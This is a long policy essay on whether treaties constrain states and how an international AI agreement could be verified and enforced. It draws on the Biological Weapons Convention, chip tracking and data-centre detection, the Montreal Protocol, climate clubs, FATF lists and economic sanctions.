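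Political scientists have disagreed about whether a treaty promise changes how members of the International Monetary Fund behave. Members that accept Article VIII of its founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international trade. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that governments that had made this promise were more likely to avoid such restrictions. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) objected that the same conditions might lead a government both to sign and to comply. Some of these conditions, such as how determined its leaders are to open the economy, are not in any data set. Using a statistical model that tries to account for unmeasured causes, she found that the promise itself had little effect.

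Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, agreed that the problem was real but rejected her answer. Her model depended on strong assumptions about how the hidden causes were distributed, and in their analysis selection explained little of the difference between the two sets of results. They also pointed out that a treaty can both attract willing states and make them behave better than they otherwise would.

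Child labour may be an example. According to an analysis on Good Authority, a political science website, democracies with a lot of child labour tend to avoid ratifying the Minimum Age Convention, which sets minimum ages for work. But the democracies that do ratify it then reduce child labour significantly. Their courts and voters can presumably hold them to the promise, which would also explain why others are reluctant to make it.

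Selection weakens the case for helping states comply, since good compliance may only mean that willing states joined. It is just as much a problem for supporters of penalties, because governments also choose which treaties have them. Penalties will look useless if governments add them only where they expect cheating, and better than they are if only already committed governments accept them. A growing commitment to open trade, for example, could have caused trade rules and trade penalties to grow stronger together.

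### Pooling the evidence

Steven Hoffman, a specialist in global health law, spent ten years leading the first attempt to combine the statistical research on treaties. His team searched 11 databases, reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects, according to his account for Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for global democracy. The team published its results in 2022 and based its pooled estimates on the 82 higher-quality studies.

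In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. They found no measurable effect overall for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security. This doesn't prove those treaties failed, since researchers have studied many of them too little to tell.

Later research supports the trade result. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?* combines 2,547 estimates from 71 papers and finds that the WTO increases trade on average, though the estimates vary widely and some are negative.

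The sizes of the effects in Hoffman's review are hard to determine. To compare studies of tariffs with studies of torture, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. An effect of 1 percentage point with a standard error of 0.2 has a Z-statistic of 5, while an effect of 10 points with a standard error of 8 has a Z-statistic of only 1.25. The pooled scores therefore show how clearly researchers could distinguish an effect from zero, but they show much less about its size.

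Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only feature of treaty design that seemed to help. Enforcement here means penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency had no clear link with success. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they include enforcement.

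The evidence is too thin for such a strong conclusion. Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, a news report on the study, gives the number of treaties with enforcement mechanisms in each field.

| Subject of treaty | Treaties evaluated | Treaties with enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security | 28 | 0 |

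Outside trade and finance, the finding that enforcement makes treaties effective appears to rest on two environmental treaties. The review compared them with 31 others, 28 of which dealt with quite different problems. If the two environmental treaties did well for some other reason, such as a cheap substitute for a pollutant, enforcement would still have looked effective. No security treaty in the review had enforcement, so the review cannot show whether it works in the field closest to AI.

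The trade treaties are also weaker evidence for penalties than they seem, since 11 of the 20 had no enforcement mechanism. However, governments may punish each other without one. Downs and colleagues note that between 1974 and 1994 the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half the cases it took to GATT, without waiting for GATT to approve. A count of written penalties misses such retaliation and may also miss loss of reputation. The plan for the review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had listed "naming and shaming" among the kinds of enforcement to examine, but the published finding concerns harsher measures.

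Treaties also seemed to have larger effects when researchers measured from the date of signing than when they measured from ratification (a state's final consent) or entry into force. Hoffman's team attributes this to socialization, in which governments come to see a rule as normal by negotiating it and joining others in accepting it. This pattern fits poorly with the finding on enforcement, because penalties written into a treaty should matter more once it is in force.

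But governments can have other reasons to move early. *Before ratification* finds that developing countries adopted car emission standards after signing trade agreements with richer countries but before ratifying them, apparently to win over groups that could have blocked ratification in the richer countries. A government might also sign a treaty just when it has decided to change its policy for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

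Some treaties may do harm. The review linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit because they expect few consequences for ignoring them. An AI treaty without checks could likewise let a government look responsible while it secretly raced to develop advanced AI.

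### The ban on biological weapons

The Soviet Union did something similar with germ weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans members from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, as well as the weapons to deliver them. Whether the treaty allows a laboratory's work often depends on its purpose, because developing a vaccine may require the same germs as developing a weapon.

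The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. No government tried this until 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running military biological laboratories. The Council voted down Russia's request for an inquiry.

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's main sponsors, but it expanded its weapons programme soon after signing. It set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that came to employ tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a breach, but Western governments understood the size of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of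 the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The Soviet leadership knew what the convention prohibited and chose to do it, so ambiguity, incapacity and delay can't explain the violation. The argument about depth fits the case much better. The United States gave up very little by signing, because President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. To comply, the Soviet Union would have had to close a large military programme that it wanted, and it faced little risk of being caught if it didn't.

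In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add verification. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages, under which states would declare their most relevant laboratories, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected it that July. American officials argued that inspectors would probably miss a determined cheat, since a small weapons laboratory looks much like an ordinary one, and that the visits could expose the secrets of drug companies and of the country's own defences against biological weapons. Because the talks needed consensus, the American rejection ended them. Members still rely mainly on annual declarations about their laboratories, which many do not send.

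The ban has still had some value. More than 180 states have joined, and no government now claims a right to have biological weapons. No state has openly used them in war since the convention took effect. Secrecy also made the Soviet weapons less useful, since a government cannot deter its enemies with a weapon it denies having. Once the evidence came out, Yeltsin's government could not defend the programme and promised to end it, though the United States and Britain were never able to confirm that it had fully done so.

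It is unclear how much of this restraint comes from the convention. Germ weapons are slow and unpredictable, and they can infect the side that uses them, so many governments might have avoided them anyway. South Africa, a member since 1975, still ran a secret programme in the 1980s. The norm appears to have stopped governments from publicly defending such weapons, but those that wanted them still worked on them secretly.

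### How far this applies to AI

Some breaches of an AI agreement would probably be innocent. Negotiators would have to define terms such as "superintelligence" for systems that nobody has built yet, and smaller countries might lack the experts to supervise their companies. Clear rules and technical help would deal with many of these cases. But the United States and China, whose conduct matters most, can hire all the experts they need, so they could not easily blame a secret project on a lack of expertise.

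The need for enforcement also depends on what the agreement requires. If governments promised to tell each other about serious accidents, they would give up little, and most might keep the promise without any penalty. That would be weak evidence that they would keep a promise to stop building more powerful systems. Downs and colleagues would expect the second promise to need much stronger enforcement. But their argument assumes that each state gains by cheating while the others comply, which is not true in an assurance game.

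Hoffman's review covered only treaties with more than two parties, so it offers little evidence about an agreement between two powers. It left out the Soviet–American arms treaties, which are probably the closest precedent for a deal between the United States and China. The review did find signs that treaties negotiated in smaller forums work better, which would favour starting with a few states, as Barrett's theory also suggests.

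The Biological Weapons Convention resembles an AI ban in that the same laboratory can do peaceful or forbidden work, and companies have secrets to protect. AI is harder to ban in one way, because few governments lost much by giving up germ weapons, which most people find repulsive, whereas advanced AI brings money, prestige and military strength. But a germ weapons laboratory can be hidden inside a vaccine factory, while training the most capable AI models currently takes very large data centres that use a great deal of electricity.

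## How breaches of an AI agreement could be detected

Inspectors could find an AI data centre more easily than a germ weapons laboratory, but they would also have to learn what its machines were doing. Better detection lets a smaller penalty deter cheating, and in an assurance game it gives each side the confidence to hold back. The ban on superintelligence proposed by Scher and colleagues relies heavily on verification because the likely parties do not trust each other.

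Inspectors don't always need to find the forbidden project to detect a breach. Baker and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that other states could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a breach, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. A treaty could also make refusal itself a breach.

### Why most proposals start with chips

Developers need data, algorithms and computing power to build an advanced AI system. Data and algorithms are easy to copy without anyone noticing, but computing power comes from physical chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons for basing rules on chips. Large training runs need buildings that use a lot of electricity, governments can restrict who gets the chips, and engineers can count the calculations in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

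Many proposals therefore set a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a rule applies. Among four proposals that would ban training above a threshold, the lowest threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and the highest is a thousand times larger.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) groups the measures in eight proposals by which of three problems they address. The first is preventing escape from control, which means ensuring that monitored chips do no forbidden work. The second is preventing uncontrolled acquisition, so that every new chip goes to a monitored site. The third is detecting hidden capacity, meaning existing chips that nobody has declared.

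An agreement needs a way to detect cheating by all three routes, because a government that wanted to cheat would choose the one where it was least likely to be caught. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching misuse of a declared data centre but only a 20% chance of finding a secret one, the government would use a secret one and face a 20% chance of being caught.

### Declaring chips and following new ones

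Each government would first declare its AI chips and the data centres that hold them. Inspectors would then visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this could start immediately because inspectors would need permission to enter but no new technology. They prefer tracking chips to tracking buildings, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites.

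Chips are also easier to follow because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates packaging them with memory. Three firms make the memory, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored site. If this failed, governments could stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a system to be technically sufficient today. It would weaken if much simpler chips became good enough for dangerous work, because somebody could then build a secret factory to make them.

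Nobody tracks chips this closely now. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 were smuggled into the country during 2024 and 2025. That was enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

A server can help verify a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Replies to several servers narrow the area. The result is only as reliable as the chip's protection against tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

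The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require chip tracking through inspections, company statements or location signals like these. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, belongs to the association, but Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, says the company's representatives privately told him it could meet the requirements. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to a request for comment.

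### Checking what declared chips are doing

A chip's location does not show how it is being used. The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one to answer customers' questions (inference). An agreement might limit training but allow inference.

One approach is to audit how a data centre uses its chips. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 6.9 million of those hours, 300,000 remain unexplained. An Nvidia H100, an older chip that researchers use as a standard unit, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so the unexplained hours could have supplied about 4.3 × 10²³ operations (FLOP). That is less than half of a 10²⁴ FLOP limit, so inspectors could rule out a breach in that month. They could not rule one out over three such months in a row, because the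 gaps would add up to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Gaps of this size would hardly matter if the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP.

Inspectors can confirm the hours in several ways. They can ask a developer to save records during training, then repeat randomly chosen pieces of the work and check whether the results match. Devices on the network can copy the data that passes between chips, and power meters can show roughly how much work the chips did in total. Another option is to limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. Such a group could still run a model that answers customers' questions, but many groups could not efficiently train a large model together.

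Software can also estimate from power use and network traffic whether chips are training a model. Ansari reports 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but only where the cloud company cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested the method against deliberate deception. Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. If 10 jobs out of 1,000 broke the rules and the software was wrong 5% of the time in either direction, it would flag nine or ten of those jobs, along with about 50 that followed the rules. The method would be more useful for choosing which jobs to inspect than for proving a breach.

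People are another source of evidence. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence, and the other three are security features inside chips, devices on the network and sensors such as power meters. They think any layer could verify an agreement by itself if states fully developed it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) doubt that an agreement should rely mainly on people, because their reports may be unreliable. They still value these reports as a second source of evidence that governments could set up quickly.

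Koopmanschap and Barten expect declared chips to stay under control even if some of these methods work less well than hoped, because inspectors could cut power to a whole site when unsure what its chips were being used for.

### Looking for undeclared sites

None of this helps with a data centre that inspectors don't know about. The research group Epoch AI has searched for large AI data centres using permits, company documents and satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch located facilities holding about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 15%. Epoch was looking only for large and visible sites, so a fuller search would find more. Epoch also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them, though often not to a building. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the other 4.5 million, which would leave roughly a million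 unaccounted for. That million is a loose upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

Satellite images can reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-class chips, because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from one public analysis, in which a computer program identified every data centre above that level in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

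Smaller data centres look more like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are far more of them to check. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide may draw more than 10 megawatts, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Smaller sites also employ fewer people who might report them.

Whether a small hidden site matters depends on the limit. The table shows how long different numbers of H100-class chips would need to reach three possible limits, assuming the same 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip. The second column gives the chance of finding the site if nobody tries to hide it.

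| Chips | Chance of finding the site | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | High | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | Fairly high | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Low | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 100 | Very low | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |

A site that outsiders would probably miss could exceed a computing limit of 10²⁴ operations in a month, but exceeding a limit of 10²⁷ within a few years would take a site that they could probably find. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, so a treaty would have to keep lowering its limit to cover the same dangers.

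This is why Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detecting hidden capacity is the first of the three tasks to fail as the limit gets smaller. The other two involve chips that inspectors already know about or can record at the factory, and a smaller limit does not make those chips harder to find. Even a secret chip factory would be larger and easier to find than the data centres inspectors would be looking for under a smaller limit. A government could make the search harder still by deliberately hiding its site. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not fully rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the largest of these would be difficult to conceal.

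Because the three problems are linked, governments could make a future treaty easier to verify by starting a chip registry now, before they agree on any limit. If every new chip went to a monitored site, states would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Every year without tracking adds to the number of chips that could be missing by then.

However, this ranking considers only what is technically possible, leaving out legal and commercial obstacles and how the United States and China would check each other's policing. The plan for controlling declared chips assumes that inspectors have continuing access to data centres, including those of a rival power. Governments might refuse such access long before hidden sites became impossible to find.

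### What works now and what needs new hardware

Ansari rates 20 hardware measures by how close they are to use. Inspectors could already visit sites, and governments could study customs data, electricity use and cloud companies' billing records. A chip registry and software-based location checks need some engineering but no scientific advance. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists checks on exported chips that governments could introduce in about a year.

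The measures that would help a treaty most are further from ready. They include secure counters inside chips that record how many operations they perform, and mathematical proof that a model came from the training run its developer declared. Ansari cites an estimate that counters and similar features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. By then, more countries might be able to make advanced chips, which would make it harder for governments to impose the features through the few companies that dominate production today. A lock that would let a training run begin only after several governments had approved it is still an idea.

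Harack and colleagues are more hopeful because they would put the new equipment outside the chip. Nobody can check the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so a government could never be sure that a rival's supplier had not added something. A separate device on the network can be much simpler, so both sides could inspect it or make it together in an older factory, perhaps after only several months of concentrated work. Installing such devices everywhere would take longer, but Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on data centre computing within a few years if they made a serious effort.

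Ansari rates what engineers have already documented, while Harack and colleagues ask what determined governments could build, so the two assessments conflict less than they seem to. The effort so far has been small. Amodo, an engineering firm that develops verification tools, describes its pilot on a single rack of Nvidia chips in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing several checks against a government-funded team that tries to defeat them and publishes the failures. According to Fortune (2026), staff from leading AI companies declared in July 2026 that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them.

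### Inspection and secrecy

An inspector with enough access to confirm that a government is keeping the rules may also see things the government wants to hide. American officials raised a similar worry in 2001 when they rejected inspections of biological laboratories. In AI, the most valuable secret is usually a model's weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone who copies them has the model. Chatham House reports that China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training processes. It adds that the United States has no incentive to restrain its own companies by treaty, since it can regulate them when it wants to.

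Engineers have proposed ways to check a model without letting anyone read it. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme in which hardware in the developer's data centre computes a short code, called a commitment, from the data and software in use. The code does not reveal the data, but changing the data later would produce a different code. The developer then sends the data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the data matches the code, run the agreed tests and release only the results. The other side's tests can also stay secret, so that the developer cannot prepare its model to pass them.

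Some leading AI chips already have part of what this needs, confidential computing, which keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner. But Ansari finds that it suits small checks on single chips better than training runs that use thousands of them. The neutral data centre does not exist yet.

This would answer only part of China's objection. No foreign official would read the weights, but China would still have to send them, encrypted, to a building it shared with its main rival. A single security flaw could give away its best model. China would also have to accept jointly inspected equipment in its own data centres, some of which may do military work. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive sites so that future inspectors would see less.

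A simpler option is for the parties to verify only a few narrow claims, such as that certain chips only run existing models, and keep everything else private. Power meters and limits on connection speed can help verify such a claim without access to the model weights, though they still reveal something about how a company uses its chips. A limit on the size of training runs may therefore be easier for China to accept than a rule that requires outsiders to test its models.

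Researchers from the United States and China are at least discussing verification. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, examine how to turn shared safety goals into claims that each side could check. They caution that finding arrangements both would accept will take more research and testing, as well as talks with the authorities.

### How much checking different rules need

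Some agreements avoid most of these difficulties. Harack and colleagues rated several kinds of agreement on whether states could verify them in 2025 and whether states could do so after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge about AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
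| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

A promise between governments to warn each other about AI accidents needs almost no inspection. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed such a system to Chinese officials in September 2026. By November, Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) described the two governments as moving forward with a formal dialogue and an emergency channel. Neither government could be sure that the other was reporting everything, but each would still be better off with some warnings than with none.

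Rules about public conduct are also fairly easy to check. If companies had to publish their safety plans, anyone could see whether they had published them, though not whether they were following the plans. Foreign governments could test a model that a company sells to the public, but this would reveal nothing about models that the company uses only internally.

A limit on training requires the whole system of declarations, chip tracking and searches, because a secret breach could give the cheater a lead. Limits on research would be even harder to verify, since a small team can develop an important idea without a large data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores possible methods, but warns that studies of verification could also guide evaders.

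## Loss of trade and chip supply as a penalty

Once inspectors have found a breach, somebody still has to penalize the violator. Other states can do this without violence by refusing to trade with it. *Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro, 2011) uses its title word to mean denying rule-breakers the benefits of cooperation and membership. The paper responds to the old complaint that international law isn't really law because it has no police. Medieval church courts mostly lacked police too, and they excommunicated people who defied them.

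In a trade dispute, a country can answer a partner's illegal tariff increase by raising its own tariffs. This kind of retaliation works badly against shared dangers. Countries can't protect endangered species by killing more of them in response to a violation, so the treaty on trade in those species requires its members to turn away animals and plants that arrive without the right papers. Answering a secret AI training run with another would also add to the danger, so the penalty would have to be something different, such as cutting off the supply of chips.

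Hathaway and Shapiro observe that treaties almost always require a ruling before uninvolved states join in a punishment, because punishing on suspicion alone could wreck the cooperation that everyone wants to keep. The endangered species treaty doesn't need this step because a customs officer can see whether a shipment has the required papers. Under an AI agreement, states could likewise refuse automatically to ship chips to an unregistered data centre, but an accusation of secret training would need a hearing.

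Outcasting is weak against states that others depend on. In a dispute over online gambling, the WTO allowed Antigua to suspend $21 million a year of its intellectual property obligations to the United States. By 2011 Antigua had not done so. It bought 58% of its imports from the United States and had much more to lose from a quarrel.

### How the ozone treaty used trade

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. The treaty could take effect only when at least eleven states with two-thirds of the world's consumption of these chemicals had joined, so states outside the treaty would face a large group of members from the start.

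Under the trade rules in UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing the chemicals the treaty first covered from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They later stopped importing products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. These bans also gave companies less reason to move their factories to non-members. However, a state could avoid the penalty without signing if a meeting of the members found that it was following the rules and had reported its data.

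Poorer countries that used little of the chemicals got ten extra years to meet the limits. China and India still stayed out at first, arguing that rich countries had caused the problem and should pay for the solution. In 1990 the members created a fund with $160 million for its first three years and promised another $80 million if those two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

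A member of the Montreal Protocol that falls behind on its obligations goes before a committee of ten states, and it can report itself. The committee may recommend help, a warning or the suspension of treaty rights, including the right to trade in the chemicals the treaty controls. In 1995 Russia announced that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. The other members restricted its CFC exports and tied further aid to its progress. Foreign donors then helped pay to close the factories, which stopped production at the end of 2000.

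Despite trade restrictions, dealers smuggled large amounts of CFCs into the United States in the 1990s, where new supplies had become expensive. The Montreal Protocol's members responded by requiring import and export licences, which the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* describes.

Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world has phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. The trade measures don't fully explain this success. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, even if no other country acted. DuPont, the largest producer, earned only about 2% of its revenue from CFCs and expected to sell the substitutes. It supported international limits in 1986, before the protocol was agreed.

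Self-interest and cheap substitutes probably explain why the leading countries acted and later agreed to much stricter limits. They don't explain as well why countries with little to gain also joined. Taiwan couldn't become a member but followed the timetable, partly to protect its exports. For China and India, the fund and the threat of trade bans came at about the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

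An AI agreement would start from a worse position than the ozone agreement did. Advanced models are the main product of the companies that build them, and no substitute offers the same profits and military uses with less danger. An AI agreement would therefore have to rely more on trade measures.

### A club with tariffs

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus tried to calculate how strong a trade penalty would have to be to make countries join a climate agreement. Members put a minimum price on each ton of carbon dioxide they emit and charge a tariff on everything they import from non-members. The tariff does not depend on how much pollution went into each product, because its purpose is to make countries join.

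He illustrates the effect with the United States, assuming that the other rich countries have joined and the agreed price is $25 a ton. The figures are gains and losses in billions of dollars a year.

| | No tariff | 4% tariff |
|---|---|---|
| United States joins | −1.2 | 35.5 |
| United States stays out | 7.0 | −8.6 |
| Advantage of joining | −8.2 | 44.1 |

Nordhaus then divided the world into 15 regions and tested tariffs from 0 to 10%. With no tariff, no region joined. At carbon prices of $12.50 or $25, a tariff of about 2% was enough for every region to join. At $50, a 5% tariff achieved over 90% of the possible benefit. But at $100, some regions stayed out even at a 10% tariff, because cutting emissions that far cost them more than the tariff. At medium tariffs, a club that required a $100 price achieved a lower average carbon price worldwide than one that required $50. Barrett's trade-off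 between broad and deep agreements therefore remains, though the tariff lets a club require somewhat deeper cuts before members leave.

The model assumes that countries keep the agreements they negotiate and that outsiders don't retaliate. Nordhaus would change trade law to forbid retaliation, but an outsider might ignore the ban. When the United States sharply raised tariffs on Chinese goods in 2025, China responded with its own tariffs and restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals that many industries need. Both governments later backed down. Nordhaus warns that his plan could damage the world trading system and would be worth it only if the climate benefits were clear.

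By his numbers, the United States should join if it sees even a 16% chance that the members will impose the tariffs. Joining costs it $8.2 billion a year before trade is counted. With the tariffs, it would lose $15.6 billion if it stayed out and gain $36.7 billion if it joined, a difference of $52.3 billion. But most of that difference comes from taxing foreign goods, since foreign sellers cut their prices to keep their customers. If the United States counted only the loss it would avoid, the chance would have to be at least 53%.

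A country that imposes a tariff may profit from it, but one that refuses to sell chips loses the sale, unless chips are so scarce that another buyer will take them at the same price. Members of a club that punishes violations by withholding chips would therefore be more tempted to overlook a violation than members of a club that uses tariffs.

A club could also require less of some countries. Iverson (2024) models a core that sets a high carbon price and a second tier that must charge a fixed fraction of it or face tariffs. In the model, with the United States and the European Union as the core, the world cuts emissions four and a half times as much as it would without coordination, but still only a third of the ideal amount. In an AI version, the countries with the leading developers might accept strict limits on training while others promised only to register their chips.

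### Pressure without a treaty

The Financial Action Task Force has used exclusion as a penalty for decades without a treaty. The G7 set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about forty members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its recommendations, which are not legally binding.

The Financial Action Task Force's power comes from two lists. Countries on the "grey list" have serious weaknesses and have agreed to fix them under closer monitoring. The task force asks governments to protect their financial systems from countries on the "black list", which in 2025 were Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. Banks do much of the enforcing. They fear penalties from their own regulators, so they check customers from listed countries more carefully or stop dealing with them.

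Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022, and in that time it passed new laws and jailed Hafiz Saeed, whom India and the United States accuse of planning the 2008 attacks in Mumbai. Passing a law doesn't prove that criminals launder less money, however. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, International Monetary Fund, 2021) estimated that listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its annual output, though some other studies have found little effect.

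An AI version would need companies to play the role that banks play for the financial lists. These could perhaps be chip sellers and cloud providers, which could lose their own licences for serving a listed country. It would probably share a weakness of the financial lists, which have never included the United States despite its long-standing gaps in identifying who owns its companies.

### How often sanctions work

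Broader economic sanctions have a longer record, but scholars disagree about how to interpret it. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott (1990), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, examined 115 cases since 1914 and counted 40 (35%) as successes. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target met the demands and one for how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied them. A product of 9 or more counted as a success, so a case could qualify even if the target met only some of the demands and sanctions were only part of the reason.

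In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape accepted only five of the 40 cases as successes, which would make the success rate across all the cases studied about 4%. He argued that force had decided 18 of the others and that in eight there was no evidence that the target had given in. He considered six to be trade disputes and three to be unclear. Elliott replied that Pape was asking whether sanctions could replace war, while she and her co-authors had asked whether sanctions helped.

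For AI, Pape's stricter test is more relevant if states want to use sanctions to avoid ever having to threaten an attack, while the higher figure is more relevant if sanctions would only add to inspections and diplomacy. The later edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* found that sanctions succeeded about half the time when the demand was modest, and less often when it was ambitious. A demand that a small country close an undeclared data centre might be modest, but a demand that China or the United States give up its best AI project would be ambitious.

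Neither count is enough to tell how well threats work. A threat works best when the target gives in before anyone imposes sanctions, and such cases are easy to miss. But sanctions that states do impose can take years to work, and a secret AI project might finish much sooner. The Security Council imposed air and arms sanctions on Libya in 1992, after the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland, and Libya handed over the two suspects in 1999.

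### Who could be cut off from chips

Because chip production is so concentrated, a small number of governments could cut off a state's supply. Of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, three rely on this by including export controls on AI chips, but only one would stop outsiders from renting chips through the cloud.

The main chip suppliers are in the United States and its partners, mainly Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. These countries could cut off China much more easily than anyone could cut off the United States. Taiwan could in principle refuse to sell to American developers, but it depends on American weapons. China's strongest means of retaliation is probably its control of rare earths, which gave it some leverage in 2025. An agreement that both sides could enforce might have to cover both chips and rare earths, so that each side could withhold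 something the other needs.

Exclusion also acts slowly, because a state keeps the chips it already has. Suppose a country with 20% of the world's AI computing power loses all new supplies while the world total doubles every year. Its share falls to 10% after one year and 5% after two, but it can still finish a training run it has already started. Hathaway and Shapiro distinguish benefits that others can stop providing from those that the excluded state has to give up itself. Sellers can refuse to ship new chips on their own, but switching off chips inside another country would require its consent, force or some remote lock.

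The penalty may also weaken if states use it too freely. Hathaway and Shapiro give the example of Burma, now Myanmar, which in 2011 was already so isolated that other states had few benefits left to withdraw. A country that expects to lose its supply of chips will try to make its own, as China is doing, and if it succeeds the threat will no longer work.

### Rewards for compliance and controls on a rival

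Chip controls can be conditional, so that a country gets chips if it follows agreed safety rules and loses them if it doesn't. Other controls are meant to keep a rival behind no matter what it does.

A penalty gives a state a reason to comply only if complying lets it avoid the penalty. Suppose a state values access to chips at 4 and loses 2 by following the safety rules. If only states that comply can get chips, it gets 4 − 2 = 2 by complying and 0 by refusing, so it complies. If it can't get chips either way, it gets −2 by complying and 0 by refusing. The controls then leave it worse off without giving it a reason to join.

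In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule offered the most advanced chips and models to places that accepted certain safety and security conditions. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

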